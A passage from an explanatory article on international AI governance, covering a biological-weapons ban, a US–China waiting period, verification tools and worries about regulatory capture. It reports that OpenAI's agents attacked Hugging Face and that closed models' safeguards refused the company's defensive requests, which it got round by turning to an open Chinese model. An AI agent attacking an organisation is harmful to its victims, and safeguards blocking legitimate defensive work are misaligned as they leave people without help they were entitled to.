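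| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | UN Security Council, or an AI summit for a voluntary version | Any permanent member can veto a Council decision |
| Checks on each other's commitments | The US–China dialogue | Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets |
| Alerts about serious incidents | The US–China channel, with more countries joining later | The governments have not explained what counts as an incident |

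The ban on biological weapons is the best fit for a large meeting. Nearly every government already rejects such weapons, so governments would give up little by agreeing to a ban, and having every country take part would help because a terrorist could use a model anywhere. The Security Council did something similar in 2004, when it obliged all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. Governments would still have to decide what a developer must do to prevent misuse, and they would probably argue over that for much longer than over the ban.

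The waiting period depends much more on China. If American companies are a year ahead, they could wait 90 days once and keep most of their lead, even if their Chinese competitors don't stop. But four such waits would use up 360 days, nearly the whole lead, unless the American companies gained time in some other way. A single wait could therefore begin as American law, but a lasting rule would need a Chinese promise and a way to check it. Passing the law first could also make an American offer more credible, because a president can't reliably promise that private companies will wait if no law requires them to.

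The AI summits could help with work that doesn't require the two powers to bargain. Switzerland could ask scientists from both countries to test ways of verifying a slowdown and report on what worked. In their letter, the employees ask for tools, and a tool that Chinese and American engineers have both tried to defeat would be more useful in a negotiation than one that only the Americans trust.

### Who would benefit from the rules

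The companies proposing these rules are also best able to follow them. Roytburg points out that extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace are easiest for a few well-funded companies to manage. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to use closed American models for defence. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open model from China instead. Delangue thinks that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger danger than powerful AI itself. He has a commercial interest in open models, just as Amodei and Altman have one in closed models, but the safeguards did hinder his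 company's defence in this case.

The objection is stronger against some of the proposals than others. Testing costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so a $5 million assessment would be a minor expense for OpenAI but might ruin a start-up. A waiting period has nearly the opposite effect, because it stops the company with the strongest model and gives its competitors time to catch up. Amodei's plan includes both, and its overall effect on competition would depend on which models it covered and who paid for the tests.

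Governments could limit the rules to the most capable models and pay for some of the testing, which would spare most small companies. Open models would still be difficult to regulate. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but people who have downloaded an open model's files can keep using it. A rule strict enough to deal with that could prevent some open models from being released, and the countries in China's new organisation would then have good reason to see it as another way of keeping technology from them.
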